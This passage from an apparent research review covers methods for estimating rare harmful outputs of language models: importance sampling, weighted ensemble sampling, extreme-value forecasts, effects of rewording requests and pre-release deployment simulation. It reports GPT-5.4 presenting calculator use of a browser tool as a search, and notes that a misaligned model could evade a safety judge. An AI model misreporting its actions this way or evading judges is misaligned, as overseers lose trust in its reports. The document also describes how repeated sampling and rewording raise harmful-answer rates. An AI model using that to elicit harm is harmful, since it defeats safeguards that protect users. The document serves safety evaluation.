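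Several flags on the same request are better evidence than one. If each flag had a 22% chance of being correct and the errors were independent, ten flags would include at least one harmful answer about 92% of the time. Errors on the same request probably tend to occur together, which would make the true figure lower. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends both collecting several flagged answers per request and correcting success rates for the judge's precision. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) made such a correction and found that success rates dropped significantly in some settings, but repeated sampling remained highly effective.

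Flagged answers also vary widely in seriousness. One of Angell and colleagues' examples, which scored 0.75, warned that the activity was illegal and then offered general steps. A judge can also miss harm, and Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that evade it.

### Estimating a rare answer from fewer samples

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, and most of the answers are refusals. Angell and colleagues reduce this compute with *importance sampling*, a standard technique for rare events. They sample from a less safe version of the model, called the *proposal*, and then correct for its higher rate of harmful answers.

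Let q(x) be the tested model's probability of giving answer x to a fixed request, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The risk of the request is the sum of q(x) h(x) over all answers. If g(x) is the proposal's probability of the same answer, then

Σ q(x) h(x) = Σ g(x) · [ q(x) / g(x) ] · h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the proposal's answers, so one can estimate it from k samples:

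estimated risk = (1/k) Σ [ q(x_i) / g(x_i) ] · h(x_i)

A harmful answer that the proposal gives 1,000 times as often as the tested model counts for one thousandth.

Suppose the tested model answers harmfully once in 10,000 times, and the proposal makes every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely, so that half the proposal's answers are harmful. About 250 of 500 samples from the proposal would be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0002, and the estimate would be 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. Its standard error would be about 4.5% of the true value. Direct sampling would need about five million answers for the same precision.

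Real proposals do much worse than this because they make some harmful answers far more likely and others only slightly more likely, so the weights vary. Angell and colleagues matched the results of 10,000 direct samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, where it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size and helped most when the behaviour was rare.

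Direct sampling is a poor check on the estimates at the lowest risks. One harmful answer in 10,000 samples is consistent with a true risk anywhere between about 2.5 in a million and 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. The evidence for the method is therefore strongest for risks of about one in 1,000 and above, and the much smaller estimates have not been checked directly.

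### Harmful answers that the proposal misses

Importance sampling requires the proposal to assign some probability to every harmful answer the tested model can give. Otherwise the estimate leaves out part of the risk. Angell and colleagues express this requirement as a finite KL(q || g), the forward KL from the tested model to the proposal, which means the proposal has to cover the tested model's modes.

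Language models give every token some probability, so the requirement nearly always holds in theory, but it can still fail in practice. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful answer, blunt and subtle, and the tested model gives each with a probability of five in 100,000. The proposal gives blunt answers half the time and subtle ones once in 100 million. Five hundred samples will almost certainly contain no subtle answer, and the estimate will be about half the true risk. If a subtle answer did turn up, its weight of 5,000 would push the estimate to about 10, which is impossible for a probability. The method is correct on average only because these rare overestimates balance a very large number of estimates that are too low.

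This gap barely affects the forward KL from the tested model, which is about 0.69 nats. The subtle answers contribute only 0.0004 nats of that because the tested model rarely gives them. The divergence from the ideal proposal, which is the tested model restricted to its harmful answers, is 8.9 nats, nearly all of it from the subtle answers. Angell and colleagues use this second divergence to choose among candidate proposals, but they have to estimate it from the candidates' own samples, so they would still miss a kind of harm that every candidate rarely or never produces.

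Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) show the problem in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, using a small model that writes children's stories and a classifier that scores each story's toxicity. They set up Angell and colleagues' method for a strict definition of toxicity, then reused its samples for broader ones. Under the strict definition, the estimate was off by 3%. Under the broadest, the estimate was 12 in 100,000 and the true rate was 29 in 100,000, an error of 58%. Safety teams often revise their definition of harm, and a proposal aimed at the old definition may rarely produce the answers that the new one adds.

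Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that takes all its samples from the tested model. It pauses partway through each batch of answers, copies the ones that look likely to turn harmful, and thins out the rest. Suppose 1,000 half-written answers each have a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look likely to turn harmful. The method might copy those ten until there are 500, each with a weight of 0.00002, and thin the other 990 to 500, each with a weight of 0.00198. Each group's total weight stays the same, so adding up the weights of the harmful answers at the end gives a correct estimate on average, even if the wrong answers were copied. In the toxicity test, the main versions of this method were off by only 1% to 2% under the broadest definition.

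Liu and colleagues also report smaller errors than importance sampling on StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, but that comparison is weak. On one disinformation request, 2.6% of direct samples were harmful, compared with 2.3% of importance samples. An importance-sampling proposal should produce harmful answers more often than the tested model does, so this result suggests that the method was not working as intended. At that rate, using the 1,024 samples each method received for direct sampling would have produced about 27 harmful answers, so neither method was necessary.

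### A million queries and one expected failure

Risks this small matter because of the number of people who use chatbots. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, the expected number of harmful outputs is one. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

If each query has a one-in-a-million risk of producing a harmful output, a million queries have a 37% chance of producing none and a 26% chance of producing two or more. Liu and colleagues cite 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, which at the same risk would mean about 2,500 harmful outputs daily. That calculation applies the same risk to every message, but most messages are ordinary requests with a much smaller risk. The expected number of harmful outputs depends on the average risk across queries, and a few very risky queries can account for most of that average. If one query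 in 10,000 had a 1% risk and the others had none, the average would still be one in a million.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) develops another method for estimating rare outputs and notes that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent after release. A developer with 1,000 test queries therefore needs a way to estimate the risk of the worst query among 100,000.

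### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a query's *elicitation probability*, p, which is the chance that a sampled answer to it shows a specified behaviour. Whether one answer is harmful is a yes-or-no result, but p is a number that can rise towards danger before any failure appears. They convert it to a score:

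ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a higher probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, its logarithm then falls along a straight line at high scores:

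log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ_n = −(log n + b) / a

Each tenfold increase in queries adds the same amount to the score, which multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and the forecast for the worst in 100,000 is 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%. In this example, 1,000 test queries would probably produce no failure, but a deployment with 100,000 queries is forecast to include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

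### How far off the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They split each set into small groups for making forecasts and large groups for checking them, and tested two Claude models and their base models. Sampling answers to so many queries would take too much compute, so they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass of the model. This measure doesn't count answers that give the same information in different words.

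Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability in 86% of cases, compared with 72% over all combinations of sizes. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The log-normal method, used for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| What they forecast | Fit to the top ten | Log-normal fit |
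|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The comparison shows that typical queries are a poor guide to extreme ones. But the average forecast error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500. A developer who makes one forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

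Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make an unsafe model look safe. The fit to the top ten underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Using more test queries also reduced the average error, from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000, probably because the top ten of 1,000 are further into the tail than the top ten of 100.

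In a smaller test closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled between 100 and 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term. Their forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of about 3 for using the highest probability in the test set as the forecast. When the highest probability rose from below one half in testing to above one half in deployment, the forecast predicted the rise 75% of the time. The error was smaller partly because a few hundred samples can only measure fairly large probabilities, which leave less room for errors of many orders of magnitude.

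### When users word the question differently

The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both from one pool, and say they did not study shifts between the two. A benchmark that contains each request in a single wording does not guarantee that its queries match the deployment distribution.

Angell and colleagues tested how much wording matters by having another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. The risk rose from 1.3 in 10 million to 28% for one request to Llama-3.1-8B, and from less than one in a million to 19% for one request to Phi-4.

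These examples pair each original with its riskiest rewrite, and picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates the difference. The researchers therefore drew 100 new answers directly from the tested models for a subset of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests with the original wording and to 61% with the riskiest rewrite. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A few of the published rewrites shorten the request or drop a phrase that signals bad intent, so some of the change may come from meaning rather than wording.

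A small share of differently worded queries can make a forecast badly wrong. If 99% of users sent the Llama request in its original form and 1% used the riskiest rewrite, the average risk would be 0.28%. An estimate based only on the original wording would be too low by a factor of about 20,000.

Including many wordings in the test set avoids this particular error. Angell and colleagues split their 7,725 rewrites at random, used 30% for testing and treated the rest as unseen. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

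1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if 1% of test queries exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 300 new queries will exceed it is 95%. These predictions closely matched the results on the remaining 70%. But each request had 25 rewrites, so the chance that none landed in the test portion was 0.7^25, or about one in 7,000. Almost every "unseen" query was therefore a rewording of a request already in the test set, so the result does not show that the method can predict risk on new subjects.

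### Comparing forecasts with real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues removed the last reply from recent ChatGPT conversations and had a model due for release write a new one. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. Across several releases, the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

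The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, instead of the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, such as in how replies are generated or how realistically tools behave. They isolated the effect of changing prompts by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from before and after its release. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

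A factor of 2.5 is compatible with rewordings that change a request's risk a millionfold, because OpenAI averaged over huge numbers of conversations, in which risky and safe wordings occur in similar proportions from month to month. It also measured fairly common behaviours. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and still recommends adversarial testing for such risks. The study therefore supports assuming a stable distribution for ordinary traffic and common faults. It gives little support for assuming one for the most dangerous requests, whose senders may change their wording as soon as the old one stops working.

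The meaning of a model's tail probability depends on the choice of prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that some methods estimate how often a fixed query produces a rare output, while others, beginning with work by Wu and Hilton, estimate how often inputs drawn from a given distribution do. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use greedy decoding, so all the randomness comes from the prompts. They break a rare event into a series of more common ones, so that a one-in-10,000 event might become four steps, each with a probability of one in ten. They applied this method to excessively long and repetitive outputs from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates changed substantially with the distribution of prompts, and they conclude that such a probability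 describes a model and a prompt distribution together. They warn against reading their estimates as rates in real use.

### The missing comparison between training objectives

None of these studies shows how the training objective affects the tail. The five models Angell and colleagues tested come from different developers and differ in size, data and safety training, any of which could explain why Olmo failed on far fewer requests than Llama. Angell and colleagues also did not sample the models before safety tuning, so the results show how much harmful probability remains but not how much the tuning removed. Jones and colleagues included base models, but their average errors combine base and tuned models.

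The calculation of how far reward training could suppress a harmful answer and the finding that preference pairs can make one more likely both suggest that the objective matters. The reward-training formula may also explain the effect of wording. Rewording the Llama request whose risk rose from 1.3 in 10 million to 28% multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about three million. If the reference model had the same odds under both wordings, a fully trained model would show this change if the second wording reduced the reward penalty for the harmful answer by 1.5 points at β = 0.1, or by only 0.15 points at β = 0.01. A weak KL penalty could thus turn a slight inconsistency in the reward model into a very large difference in risk. Nobody has tested this, and the tuning of these models may have stopped far from the fully trained state that the formula assumes.

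To test this, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same examples of harmful and safe answers, using likelihood, reward training with each direction of the KL penalty, and preference pairs. They would then estimate the probability of a harmful answer to the same requests in many wordings, before and after training. Comparing copies with similar greedy refusal rates would show whether some objectives leave more probability on harmful answers that greedy decoding doesn't reveal.

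*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes agents so that their worst cases are easier to forecast. During training, it splits the tasks into a small set and a large one, and uses Jones and colleagues' method to predict the worst case in the large set from the small one. An agent could become more predictable without becoming safer, so a developer would still need to measure the size of the risk separately.
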